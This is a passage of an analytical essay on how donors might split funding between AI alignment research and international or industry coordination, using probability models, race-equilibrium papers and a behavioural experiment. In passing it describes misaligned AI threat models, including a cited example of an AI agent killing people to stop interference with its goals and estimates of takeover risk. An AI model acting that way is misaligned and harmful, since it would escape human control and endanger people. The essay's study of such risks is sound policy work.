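| Either enough | 68% | 0.8 points | 0.4 points |

If a good outcome requires success in both fields, progress on alignment helps only if coordination also succeeds, which has a one-in-five chance. If success in either field is enough, the same progress helps when coordination fails, which is four times as likely. The donor should therefore strengthen the weaker field when both are necessary and the stronger field when either is enough.

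A point of progress may also cost more in one field than in the other. On these numbers, coordination is the better buy in both rows if a point of it costs less than half as much as a point of alignment, and alignment is the better buy in both if a point of coordination costs more than three times as much. Between those limits, the donor has to decide which row is closer to the truth. If the two rows are equally likely, a point of either is worth 0.5, though weighing possible worlds this way raises its own problems.

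### Four possible outcomes

Neither row is realistic, since success in one field would probably help somewhat without guaranteeing anything. A more general version needs four estimates of the chance that things go well: v₀ if neither field succeeds, v₁ if only alignment does, v₂ if only coordination does, and v₃ if both do. The overall chance is

(1 − a)(1 − c)v₀ + a(1 − c)v₁ + (1 − a)c v₂ + ac v₃.

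The interaction between the fields is

I = v₃ − v₁ − v₂ + v₀.

One point of progress on alignment then adds (v₁ − v₀) + c × I points, and one point on coordination adds (v₂ − v₀) + a × I. When I is positive, the two fields are complements, so success in one raises the value of the other. When I is negative, they are substitutes. I is 1 if a good outcome requires both and −1 if either is enough.

Suppose two donors disagree only about the chance of a good outcome if alignment succeeds and coordination fails. Both put the chance at 10 per cent if neither field succeeds, 40 per cent with coordination alone and 90 per cent with both, and both accept that a is 0.6 and c is 0.2. The optimist thinks aligned systems would help governments keep the peace, so she puts the chance with alignment alone at 80 per cent. The pessimist thinks they would mostly make rivals more dangerous, and puts it at 30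 per cent.

| | Interaction (I) | Gain from one point on alignment | Gain from one point on coordination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | −0.2 | 0.66 points | 0.18 points |
| Pessimist | +0.3 | 0.26 points | 0.48 points |

The optimist values progress on alignment almost four times as much as progress on coordination, while the pessimist values it about half as much. Even if they agreed about every experiment and treaty, they could still disagree about where to donate, because they expect different outcomes in a world with aligned AI but no agreements.

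People also disagree about how well coordination could do without alignment. In a 2021 interview on the AXRP podcast, Paul Christiano considered a society that has handed much of its work to AI systems that don't do what people want. If nothing else does the work nearly as efficiently, people have no good way to opt out, and he thought getting them to opt out "might be a very hard coordination problem". They may also be unsure whether anything is going wrong. If he is right, v₂ is low for any agreement that asks people to give up systems they already depend on. It could be higher for an agreement that takes effect before people depend on them.

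### Reducing the alignment tax or paying it

Christiano's distinction between reducing the alignment tax and paying it helps show when the two fields complement each other. EA Forum contributors trace it to his talk *Current work in AI alignment*, posted online in April 2020. Technical researchers can reduce the tax by speeding up work on kinds of AI that are already easy to align, or by finding ways to align the kinds that developers already use. Campaigners can persuade individual developers to pay the tax, or help groups of them agree to pay it together. In LessWrong's entry on the tax, markovial and Dakara describe paying it as a matter of will, because companies and governments must accept the extra cost of waiting until a system is aligned.

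A developer will build the aligned system if the alignment tax, meaning the performance lost by making the system aligned, is no greater than the loss it will accept. Suppose the tax is 30 per cent and a company under pressure from rivals will accept a loss of only 10 per cent. One project would cut the tax by 10 points, and another would raise the loss the company will accept by 10 points. The two projects are complements because the company will build the aligned system only if both succeed, which would bring the tax and the loss it will accept to 20 per cent.

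If the tax were 20 per cent instead, either project could close the gap alone and the other would add nothing, so the two would be substitutes. Someone who expects a large tax therefore has reason to fund both kinds of work, while someone who expects a small one can choose whichever is easier. If the tax is zero, coordination is unnecessary. If alignment would destroy all of a system's performance, the only useful agreement is one not to build the system.

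The example leaves out an advantage of agreements. A company that gives up 30 per cent of performance alone may lose its customers, but if all its rivals do the same under an agreement, it keeps its place in the market. Formal models of racing describe how rivals respond to one another's choices.

### More time for researchers, and something for negotiators to agree on

Coordination can also raise the chance of solving alignment by giving researchers more time. Suppose they have a 60 per cent chance without an agreement, and a 75 per cent chance if an agreement gives them five more years. Each percentage point added to the chance of an agreement would then add 0.15 points to the chance of solving alignment. For someone who thinks the extra years would raise the chance only from 95 to 97 per cent, or from 2 to 3 per cent, the gain would be 0.02 or 0.01 points. Extra time is therefore worth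 most to people who think alignment is difficult but achievable.

Extra time is worth more with more researchers if every year of a researcher's work is equally productive, because doubling the staff then doubles what each extra year achieves. But if returns to all the work done so far are logarithmic, N people working for t years produce a benefit that grows with log(N × t), which equals log N + log t. An extra year is then worth the same however many researchers there are, and the two kinds of work are neither complements nor substitutes. Time still has a special value where experiments must follow one another, because a larger staff can't run next year's experiment before seeing this year's result.

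*The current alignment plan, and how we might improve it*, a 2023 talk by an alignment researcher, describes this division of labour. The speaker's job was to help developers make the best of whatever situation they were in, while others tried to keep that situation from straining alignment techniques too much. In a comment added later, the speaker was more hopeful about making companies careful, and suggested aiming for coordination that would lower the chance of an AI takeover to 1 per cent rather than about 10. That nine-point difference is nearly as large as Toby Ord's whole estimate of the risk from misaligned AI.

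Research can in turn make agreements easier to reach. In a 2020 post that rated ten areas of AI research, the AI researcher Andrew Critch argued that the most important use of such research is to prepare for "governance demands", meaning social and political pressure for AI to have some effect or avoid one. Legislators usually require only what looks technically achievable. Large companies can easily claim that a demand is impossible to meet if the necessary methods are ten years away, but this is harder if the methods are one year away or already exist. A company that meets the demand also undermines rivals who say it can't be done. Critch insists that researchers should not exaggerate how complete their solutions are, because a demand gains support only if people can trust the demonstration that it can be met.

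By this argument, some of a donor's spending on technical work counts as spending on coordination. Critch thinks that interpretability, the study of how a model reaches its outputs, could help rival countries cooperate by letting each see what the other's systems were doing. Methods for verifying limits on data centres would have a similar effect.

### Critch's case against aligning one system at a time

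Critch also argued in the post that most alignment research does little to prevent extinction. By alignment he means getting an AI system to do what one person or institution wants. He considers this a good first step, but thinks that extra effort would do more good elsewhere, for four reasons:

1. Companies will pay for much of this research anyway, because they need products that work reliably and do what customers want.
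2. Companies release a system once it is reliable enough, so better alignment mostly brings the release forward.
3. Earlier releases leave governments less time to agree on treaties about AI.
4. The most difficult dangers come from many people and many AI systems acting on one another, and aligning each system with its own user does not remove them.

The fourth reason is partly about scale. If people delegate tasks to AI a million times and any one of those decisions could lead to disaster, Critch calculates that we would need to be 99.99994 per cent sure each decision is safe to be even 55 per cent sure that all of them are. He later wrote that giving everyone an obedient AI would increase each person's power without making society any better at surviving. He attributed more of his estimated extinction risk to problems of this kind than to individual systems that disobey.

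Critch gave each research area marks out of ten. These are some of them:

| Research area | Helpfulness against extinction | Neglect in 2020 | Forecast neglect in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning people's preferences | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Reliability in unfamiliar conditions | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Theory of agents and their decisions | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| Interpretability | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Combining many people's preferences | 7 | 5 | 4 |
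| Accountability | 8 | 7 | 5 |

He called the scores entirely subjective and assigned them with almost no deference to other researchers. His neglect score measures how far technical progress falls short of what is needed, so it can't be used as R, the yearly resources in the earlier formula. The scores only partly fit his argument. The most neglected area in 2020 was the theory of agents, which he classes as work on single AI systems, and interpretability also scored highly, although it usually concerns one system and one person. The scores give more support to the claim that companies will do the alignment work they can sell than to the claim that all work on single systems is well supplied.

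*Safeguarding the Safeguards* (2023) also treats alignment as important for both commerce and safety, but draws a milder conclusion. It advises public-interest institutions to think systematically about which alignment efforts would do the most good and which could do harm.

Critch later argued more broadly that no technical advance in AI is safe in itself. A system that obeys its user will also obey a user who wants help building a dangerous system. He argued that a researcher needs a social model, an account of how people, companies and governments will use an advance, to know whether it helps humanity. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes a similar assumption in system safety, a field that has studied accidents with automated systems for decades. Engineers in that field do not expect design choices in a model or algorithm to be enough to ensure safety, and they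 also examine where people use the system, whom it affects and which institutions surround it.

In the talk *Sociotechnical AI safety*, the AI researcher David Krueger describes a "ditch of danger" that supports Critch's second and third reasons. Nobody has a reason to release a badly aligned system, because it is useless, but a partly aligned system is useful enough to sell without being reliable enough to trust. Krueger imagines earning a billion dollars from a system with a one in a million chance of killing everybody. With eight billion people alive, the expected loss is 8,000 lives, but nearly all of it falls on other people, so the seller may go ahead. An agreement to hold back such systems would make partial progress on alignment less dangerous.

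### Replies to Critch

In the discussion of the 2020 post, Christiano questioned the second reason. He thought a company might weigh reliability together with other qualities, such as speed, and release a system when the total is high enough. Suppose a system scores 40 for reliability and 40 for speed, both scores rise by 5 a year, and the company releases it when they add up to 100. It comes out in two years with a reliability of 50. If new research adds 10 points of reliability now, the system comes out a year earlier and is safer, with a reliability of 55.

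Critch answered that reliability matters so much that he treats it as roughly the only factor. On his view, the company waits until reliability reaches, say, 60, so the same research brings the release forward from four years to two without changing reliability at release.

Each could be right about different properties of a system. Critch may be right about reliability that customers notice, while a company may trade away safety properties that customers don't notice.

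How much the third reason matters depends on whether a good outcome requires both alignment and coordination or just one of them. If the chance of success is 0.6 for alignment (a) and 0.2 for coordination (c), and both are required, raising a by one percentage point is harmful overall if it lowers c by more than a third of a point. If either is enough, it would have to lower c by more than two points to be harmful overall.

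Christiano also thought Critch had left out the most direct benefit. Very capable AI systems might try to do things nobody wants, and developers can prevent this if they have better control over what their systems try to do. He added that aligned AI could help people negotiate and draft agreements, so using it for safety need not involve anyone taking over the world. He agreed that improving institutions is among the most important things anyone can do, but doubted that computer scientists are the best people to do it.

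Other readers used Critch's own argument about governance demands to support alignment. Legislators can more easily forbid products that behave in ways nobody wants if better methods for preventing this exist. One reader pointed out that most demands will be vague instructions, such as "be fair". To meet them, developers must train a system to behave that way and then make sure it does so in new situations. Critch scored these two areas lowest. Another reader suggested that an AI would have to be well aligned with individuals before it could draft a contract between two people under rules set by a third.

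Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, accepts that companies have strong incentives to align their products, so he put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned goals at only about 10 per cent even if nobody worked on the problem for the sake of the long-term future. He disagrees with Critch mainly because he is much more optimistic that ordinary governance will handle the remaining problems, which gives him a higher v₁, the chance that things go well with alignment alone. Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, listed other factors that the choice depends on, including how fast each field would progress by default and whether alignment with society can advance before alignment with individuals. She was less convinced than Critch that the social problem should come first.

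Critch's broader claim about social models also met the objection that if the main danger is that nobody can specify a safe goal, and not that AI obeys the wrong people, then better obedience helps on average, even if it speeds up AI. But this objection relies on a simple social model too, because it assumes that the people who control obedient AI will usually not use it to cause a catastrophe. A researcher who works only on obedience needs some reason to believe that assumption.

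### Dividing effort between layers of protection

For cases where any one safeguard can stop a disaster, a 2020 paper offers a simple rule. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, describe three layers of protection: preventing a catastrophe, responding before it becomes global, and surviving it if it does. A risk causes extinction only if it gets past all three, so the chance of extinction is the product of three chances:

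P(gets past prevention) × P(then gets past response) × P(then gets past resilience).

Halving any of the three chances halves the result. A funder should therefore compare how many times the available money could halve each chance, rather than how many percentage points it could take off. A chance close to 100 per cent is often hard to halve. For instance, little can stop the damage from becoming global after a large asteroid hits the Earth, so Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would instead spend on deflecting asteroids and securing food supplies.

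The rule works for alignment and coordination if success in either is enough for a good outcome. With a at 0.6 and c at 0.2, alignment fails 40 per cent of the time and coordination 80 per cent, so both fail 32 per cent of the time. Raising a to 0.8 or c to 0.6 would halve this to 16 per cent. That takes 20 points of progress in alignment or 40 in coordination, which is why a point of alignment was worth twice as much in the table. If a good outcome requires both, the donor should compare how far each chance of success could grow. Here c could double twice, but a could not double because it is already above 0.5.

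The best division also depends on the size of the budget. Suppose the first $100 million spent on alignment would halve its chance of failure and the next $100 million would cut the remaining chance by a quarter, while the first $100 million spent on coordination would cut its chance of failure by a third. A donor with $100 million should spend it all on alignment. A donor with $200 million should split it evenly, because that leaves a third of the original risk (½ × ⅔), whereas spending it all on alignment leaves three eighths (½ × ¾). Cotton-Barratt and colleagues accordingly recommend spreading money over all the layers only when the total is fairly large. A small donor can put everything into one layer and still contribute to balanced spending overall, if others are funding the rest.

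Misaligned AI is a difficult case for the later layers, response and resilience. One of the paper's examples is an AI agent that kills people to stop them from interfering with its goals. Such an agent could anticipate plans for survival, which weakens resilience, and its power might grow so fast that people would have few chances to respond. Most of the protection would then have to come from prevention, which includes both alignment research and agreements. Coordination could also strengthen the response if governments had prepared a way to shut down AI development.

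Cotton-Barratt and colleagues did not model how one layer affects another, but they note that travel restrictions during a pandemic could slow research on a treatment. Similarly, a ban on training large models might keep alignment researchers from studying the systems they most need to understand.

Alignment and coordination can also fail for the same reason. Suppose relations between the leading powers are equally likely to be hostile or calm. If they are hostile, the chance that alignment succeeds (a) is 0.3 and the chance that coordination succeeds (c) is zero. If they are calm, a is 0.9 and c is 0.4. The averages are still 0.6 and 0.2, but if either success is enough, the chance of a good outcome falls from 68 to 62 per cent because the two now tend to fail together.

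Peace work would change the odds of hostility itself. In this example, making calm relations one percentage point more likely raises the chance of a good outcome by 0.64 points if success in either alignment or coordination is enough, and by 0.36 points if both are necessary. In both cases, the benefit falls between those of a one-point gain in alignment and a one-point gain in coordination. The one-point gain in peace may also be the most expensive of the three.

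## How competition changes the value of safety research

The comparison of four outcomes assumed that researchers could raise the chance of solving alignment without changing how fast companies develop AI. But companies may respond to safer methods by going faster, which would cancel some of the benefit. Alternatively, safer methods may make it easier for companies to settle on a safe pace. Models of races help show when each response is likely.

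### Race equilibria

A race is in equilibrium when no competitor could do better by changing its own speed or safety while the others keep theirs the same. All of them may still prefer a different outcome. If three companies each skip a month of testing for fear of falling behind, they finish in the same order they would have otherwise, but with less thoroughly tested systems.

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman applied this idea to AI in a 2016 model, which *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) restates and extends. Each company has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The company with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its level of safety is the chance of avoiding disaster. The model also includes "enmity", or how much a company minds losing. At an enmity of 0.4, a company considers a rival's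 victory 40 per cent as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the leader is 0.2 ahead in capability, enmity is 0.4, and both companies know this. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, letting it win is worth 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.3, to the follower. The follower could draw level by cutting its safety to 0.3, but winning would then also be worth 0.3, so it has no reason to try. If the leader chose 0.6, the follower would gain by cutting its safety to just under 0.4 and overtaking. The leader's safety therefore equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

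Now suppose that n companies have capabilities spread evenly between 0 and μ. As long as μ is no larger than enmity, e, the average risk of disaster is

1 − μ / (e × (n + 1)).

In this model, alignment research that halves the alignment tax, the cost of complete safety, reduces risk as much as work that halves enmity by making rivals half as afraid of each other's victory. The model measures capability against the alignment tax, so halving the tax doubles μ. With three companies, a μ of 0.4 and an enmity of 0.8, the average risk is 87.5 per cent, and either change lowers it to 75 per cent.

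Bova and colleagues use the model to study a windfall clause, a promise by companies to give away part of any enormous profits from AI. Losing then matters less, because the winner keeps less. In the two-company example, suppose both companies pledge half the prize to causes, and each regards a gain for those causes as only 20 per cent as bad as a disaster. Effective enmity falls from 0.4 to about 0.22, and the leader's safety rises from 0.5 to 0.9. An agreement can therefore make a race safer without limiting anyone's speed, provided the companies believe the winner will pay.

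### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

How much an agreement can achieve depends on whether its members would want to break it. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, so an agreement needs penalties. In a trust dilemma, each side would rather hold back if the other does and races only if it expects the other to race, so mutual restraint and mutual racing are both equilibria.

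In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race between the United States and China to build superintelligence would be a trust dilemma. They start by assuming, as people who want America to race do, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and act rationally to survive. If so, a rival might attack before the project was finished. Losing control of a system able to defeat a superpower would also be disastrous, and whoever controlled it could overthrow the government at home. Winning is therefore dangerous enough that both states should prefer that nobody builds superintelligence.

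In Katzke and Futerman's illustration, each state gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state that thinks its rival will hold back with probability p expects 10p from restraint and 2p + (1 − p) from racing, so it should hold back whenever p is above 1/9. If mutual restraint were worth only 3, p would have to be above 1/2. The better mutual restraint is than racing, the less certain each state has to be that the other will hold back, which is why Katzke and Futerman think imperfect verification could be enough.

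They also give an example in which a rational state would race. America thinks that if it builds superintelligence, it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. It thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build it, which it considers as bad as losing control, so it builds. If America put its own chance of losing control at 30 per cent, it would hold back, so alignment research that lowered this estimate to 10 per cent would lead it to race.

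Fudenberg and Koh reach a similar conclusion about companies in *Racing to Ruin* (2026). When the risk of disaster is low compared with the profit from a more advanced system, a company keeps developing whatever its rival does. When the risk is high, it wants to stop if and only if its rival stops. So whether the rivalry is a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma depends on how dangerous the competitors think AI is. Some company leaders talk as if they are in a trust dilemma. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get.

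Even in a trust dilemma, slow or unreliable information can keep a race going. Fudenberg and Koh show that both companies may race until disaster strikes if a company takes too long to notice that its rival has stopped, or if each has too much doubt that the other is rational. Faster detection does not always help, because a company may prefer to wait for proof that its rival has stopped before stopping itself. When trust is moderate, a small improvement in monitoring can therefore remove the equilibrium in which both stop at once, and only a larger improvement restores it.

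### A race with a shared danger and a prize

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how companies would respond to better safety research. In its scenario, three equal companies develop AI from the point where it can automate machine-learning engineering to the point where it surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed this takes 18 months. Each company uses 50 per cent of its computing power for research to make AI more capable, 5 per cent for safety research, and the rest for serving customers.

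Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, that makes every later stage less dangerous. At any moment, the danger is

(danger of having a system this capable + danger of making it more capable) × e^(−S).

A year of safety research at the usual rate cuts the danger at each later stage by about 64 per cent. Slowing down leaves more time for this research, but it also means spending longer with each dangerous system. A catastrophe caused by any one of the three companies destroys the business of all of them.

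A company's payoff is its expected earnings, discounted for any delay, multiplied by the chance that no catastrophe happens. Those earnings include a prize for commercial leadership, which a company is more likely to win if it finishes early. A company a year ahead of two equal rivals has a 55 per cent chance of winning the prize, compared with about 33 per cent if all three are level.

At this speed, the three companies face a 75 per cent risk of catastrophe. Gan took this figure from an example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then set the strength of the competition so that racing companies would choose to spend 50 per cent on capability research. From these assumptions, the model estimates how the risk would change under different policies.

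To see why the companies go so fast, consider one more month of delay. If all three slow down together, they keep the same chances of winning the prize and lose only 0.25 per cent of their earnings to the delay. They should therefore accept it if it lowers the total hazard by at least 0.25 per cent. A company that slows down alone removes only the danger from its own systems, a third of the total, so the threshold for delay triples to 0.75 per cent. It also becomes less likely to win the prize, which adds another 7.5. The general formula for the threshold is

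N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π,

where N is the number of companies (3), r the monthly discount rate (0.25 per cent), κ the effect of a month's lead on the odds of winning (7.5 per cent), and π the prize's share of what is at stake (one half). The result is about 8.3 per cent, or 33 times the threshold for companies that slow down together.

This also explains why a promise to slow down would not hold in Gan's model, even with a 75 per cent risk. Katzke and Futerman let each side choose only between racing and holding back, while a company in Gan's model can also go slightly faster than it promised. When everyone is moving slowly, a company that speeds up a little adds very little danger but improves its chance of winning the prize. Two companies that would both reject an all-out race may therefore still need inspectors to stop small increases in speed from leading to one.

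### Safety research against rules on speed

The table gives the risk under several changes to the model.

| Change | Computing power spent on capability research | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 75% |
| One company almost stops capability research | 35% at the other two | 57% |
| Every company raises its safety share from 5% to 25% | 75% | 53.6% |
| The prize is half as large a share of what is at stake | 8% | 49% |
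| A common rule on speed, with at most 12 months' delay | 8% | 47% |
| Safety research becomes twice as productive | 95% | 44% |
| A common rule on speed, with no limit on delay | 0.06% | 6% |

In the abstract, Gan stresses the contrast between racing and a common rule with no limit on delay, which lowers the risk by 69 percentage points. But such a rule is close to a halt. It stretches development from 18 months to 69 months, and a company that secretly used 1 per cent of its computing power for capability research would be using about 17 times as much as the rule allowed. If governments would accept no more than a year's delay, the best common rule leaves a risk of 47 per cent, while doubling the productivity of safety research leaves 44 per cent. The inputs are too uncertain for that difference to matter, but the comparison shows that the case for coordination depends heavily on how much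 delay people think they can get.

Better safety research reduces risk by less when companies respond to it by racing faster. If safety research became 25 per cent more productive and the companies kept their old speed, the risk would fall from 75 to 63 per cent. Instead, they raise their capability spending from 50 to 61 per cent, and the risk falls only to 66 per cent. Across the improvements that Gan tests, faster racing offsets between 26 and 34 per cent of the gain.

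The companies speed up because better safety research leaves less danger for an extra month of delay to remove, while their threshold for delay stays at 8.3 per cent. When productivity doubles, they use 95 per cent of their computing power for capability research and 5 per cent for safety, leaving none for customers. The model omits customer payments, which a real company would want to keep. If that revenue kept capability research at 50 per cent of computing power, the risk would be 32 per cent instead of 44.

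A modest agreement could have the same effect. Suppose the companies only promise not to go faster than they do now. Without better safety research, this promise changes nothing, because they already choose that speed. If safety research becomes twice as productive, the promise lowers the risk by another 12 points, so work on this kind of agreement and alignment research are complements. The agreement would still need monitoring, but it is less demanding than a rule that makes everyone slow down.

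A strict common rule and better safety research are substitutes when their effects are measured in percentage points. Doubling the productivity of safety research cuts risk by 31 points in a race but by only about two under an unlimited common rule, where risk falls from 5.8 to 3.5 per cent. As a proportion, though, the doubling removes about 40 per cent of the remaining risk in both cases. The rule and the research therefore behave much like Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg's layers of protection.

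Devoting more computing power to safety helps less than making the research more productive. In Gan's model, half of the learning needs no dedicated computing power, and the other half grows with the square root of the computing power devoted to safety. Raising every company's safety share from 5 to 25 per cent therefore makes learning only 1.6 times as fast. Each company would have to devote 45 per cent of its computing power to safety to double the speed of learning by this means alone. This gives donors a reason to favour research that finds better methods over campaigns for a fixed safety budget.

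The same calculation implies a limit on what the White House Accord could achieve. Its controls and audits leave companies free to choose their speed, so in the model each company gains as much from racing as before. If the audits led every company to spend 25 per cent on safety, the risk would still be 53.6 per cent. Gan does not model how well the audits would work, for instance whether an auditor would catch a dangerous system before release.

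One company acting alone can achieve nearly as much as this. If it almost stops capability research, its two rivals cut theirs from 50 to 35 per cent, and the risk falls by 18 percentage points to 57 per cent. That reduction is only 27 per cent of what the same limit would achieve if it bound all three companies, and it is as large as it is mostly because the model assumes that each company causes a third of the danger. If the most capable company caused more of the danger, its restraint would be worth more, and a donor might do well to concentrate on persuading that company.

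If every company published its capability research immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the same pace as under the common rule. In practice, companies release results late or keep some of them private. Published results would also reach foreign rivals, an effect Gan leaves out.

None of these figures includes the cost of the change. A campaign with a one in 20 chance of securing the 12-month rule would reduce risk by 1.4 points on average. A research programme with about a one in six chance of making safety research 25 per cent more productive would do about as much good. A donor would have to judge which of the two was easier to find. Doubling spending on alignment research would probably not double its productivity.

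### How the result changes with the inputs

If the risk at full speed is 25 per cent instead of 75, coordination can reduce it by less. An unlimited common rule then lowers the risk by 21 points, to 3.8 per cent. The threshold for a company acting alone falls to 1.7 per cent, about seven times the threshold for companies acting together. Gan does not test more productive safety research in this case, so the near tie between better research and a 12-month rule may not hold at this lower risk.

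The model doesn't fit if the risk is below about 12 per cent, because companies would then go faster than Gan assumes even without a prize. Median estimates in surveys of AI researchers are 5 to 10 per cent, and Toby Ord's estimate for misaligned AI is also 10 per cent. These estimates aren't directly comparable with the model's, because they include worlds where AI develops slowly or never reaches this stage. But a donor who thinks even a full-speed race would carry only a 10 per cent risk can't use the model's figures to choose between research and coordination.

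Other inputs matter less for the value of a common rule. If development at full speed takes 36 months instead of 18, an unlimited rule leaves a risk of 4 per cent and a 12-month rule leaves 43 per cent. The number of companies makes a larger difference. The risk is 53 per cent with two racing companies and 81 per cent with four or five, assuming that the danger at a given speed doesn't depend on their number.

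All of these numbers are illustrative judgements, and nobody has measured the danger of a month of AI development or the protection that a month of safety research provides. The model also makes several simplifying assumptions:

- Each company chooses one research share and keeps it throughout, so it can't slow down to reward a rival or speed up to punish one.
- The danger ends once AI surpasses human scientists in every field, which would be far too optimistic if control could fail later.
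- Computing power grows at the same rate whatever the companies do.
- The common rule maximises the companies' joint profits and ignores harm to everyone else.

### When faster safety progress helps companies hold back

If companies can respond to each other, better safety research may have the opposite effect on their speed. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can change their speed at any time and see what the other does. Safety advances at a constant rate, a fraction g of their maximum speed of AI development. There is no risk as long as the leading system stays within what safety methods can handle. If it goes further, a disaster may permanently end both companies' profits.

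The companies can either race or pace. When they pace, they advance together at the speed of safety, and if one is ahead, it usually slows down until the other catches up. Their choice depends on how the yearly risk compares with the extra profit from racing. Let α be the rate at which a company's own progress raises its profits, and β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. If the yearly risk is constant whenever AI has outrun safety, there are two cutoffs:

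- Below (1 − g) × (α − β), permanent pacing is not an equilibrium, because racing pays better even when both do it.
- Above (1 − g) × α, racing at all times is not an equilibrium, because a company would gain by slowing down even while its rival raced.

Between the two cutoffs, both pacing and racing are equilibria. The companies would prefer that both pace, but neither can make that happen by slowing down on its own.

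Suppose a year of racing raises a company's profits by 20 per cent, a rival's year of racing lowers them by 10 per cent, and the yearly risk is 4 per cent.

| Speed of safety progress (share of maximum AI speed) | Lower cutoff | Upper cutoff | Equilibria at 4% yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 10% | Racing |
| 70% | 3% | 6% | Racing or pacing |
| 90% | 1% | 2% | Pacing |

Faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain because companies that pace can advance faster, so they give up less by not racing. In this example, fast enough safety progress rules out a permanent race. But if the risk starts at zero and grows in proportion to AI's lead over safety, a race remains possible at low enough levels of danger, however fast safety advances. When safety moves almost as fast as AI, racing companies extend that lead so slowly that the danger takes a long time to build up.

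The effect of alignment research depends largely on what kind of progress it makes. If it raises the level of capability that people can handle safely, it speeds up g and favours pacing, but if it only makes unsafe systems somewhat less dangerous, it lowers the yearly risk and favours racing. In the middle row of the table, cutting the yearly risk from 4 to 2 per cent would take it below the lower cutoff of 3 per cent. Companies that had been pacing with no risk would then start to race and face a risk of 2 per cent a year.

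Hidden progress makes pacing harder. A company that keeps its newest model secret for six months can race for that long before its rival notices. If safety advances at 70 per cent of the maximum speed, the company gains a lead worth almost two months of full-speed work, which its rival may never make up. When the risk is between the two cutoffs, pacing lasts only if companies discover a rival's racing soon enough. The outside evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit are valuable partly because they could tell a company's rivals sooner if it started to race.

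In the 2016 model, by contrast, more information about each other's capabilities could make the race more dangerous. Companies in that model choose their level of safety only once, so a company that learns its lead is small can respond only by taking fewer precautions. Transparency does more good when companies still have time to respond to each other's choices.

### Why the two models disagree

Gan's assumptions about what safety progress does differ from Fudenberg and Koh's. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, some pace of development is completely safe, and better research raises it, which makes staying at that pace more profitable. In Gan's model, companies face some danger at every pace, and when research makes each stage safer, they have less to gain from waiting. They also can't threaten to speed up if a rival does, so nothing enforces a promise to slow down.

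In part of Gan's results, however, better safety research slows the race. When safety research is a quarter less productive than in his main case, the companies use 95 per cent of their computing power for capability research, and the risk is 89 per cent. Raising productivity to the main-case level makes them cut that share to 50 per cent, and the risk falls to 75 per cent. If they had used 50 per cent in both cases, the risk would have fallen less, from 86 to 75 per cent. They raise the share again only if productivity improves beyond the main-case level.

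Delay is worth most when safety research is moderately productive. A month's wait provides little protection if the research achieves almost nothing, and little danger is left to remove if it achieves a great deal. Gan's main case is close to the point where delay is most valuable to racing companies. This is because Gan took another judgement by the AI Futures Project, that a system of government limits on risk would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 40 per cent, and treated it as the effect of a 12-month pause.

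A donor who thinks today's safety research is weak therefore has reason to expect that improving it would also slow the race. A donor who thinks it is already fairly productive should expect faster racing to cancel perhaps a third of the benefit. In Gan's model, alignment research still lowers the risk in both cases. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, it could raise the risk, because a small fall in the yearly risk can end a stable arrangement in which companies pace themselves. This matters only if companies are already pacing themselves or would otherwise start to.

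### An experiment on falling behind

All these models assume that competitors calculate their best response. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in a simple race. They recruited 471 people online and analysed 2,888 decisions by 338 of them. Participants played in pairs, each taking the role of a company developing a technology.

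In every round, both players chose safe or unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and earned more immediately. After the fifth round, the game had a one in five chance of ending each time, and whoever was ahead at the end won a prize of 100 units. But the winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of this grew with the share of unsafe choices, up to 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

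The results supported neither of the researchers' two main preregistered predictions. Players with a maximum risk of 90 per cent chose unsafe development about as often as those with 60 per cent, a difference of less than 0.03 standard deviations. Players' general willingness to take risks, measured beforehand, did not predict their choices either. The 10 per cent group, added later, differed from the other two by about a third of a standard deviation, apparently because its players made more unsafe choices.

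When the researchers then looked for other patterns, the clearest was that players tended to copy their rivals. In a model without interactions between the factors, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just made one. A player who would otherwise choose unsafe development half the time would then choose it about 70 per cent of the time. In the type of analysis the researchers had registered in advance, the effect was smaller and narrowly missed statistical significance. There, the odds were about 1.3 times as high for a player who had just chosen safe development.

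The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen safe development, each step a player was behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third. This result was barely significant (p = 0.048), and it lost significance when the researchers left out each player's first choice (p = 0.113). Among players who had just made an unsafe choice against a safe rival, the estimated effect was reversed, with those who were ahead making more unsafe choices. Fear of falling behind may still drive unsafe development, but this experiment is weak evidence that it does.

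The design also limits what we can learn about AI companies. Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show how people would have behaved without competition. An unsafe winner lost only their own earnings, whereas an AI catastrophe would harm everyone. Company leaders have advisers, shareholders and months to decide.

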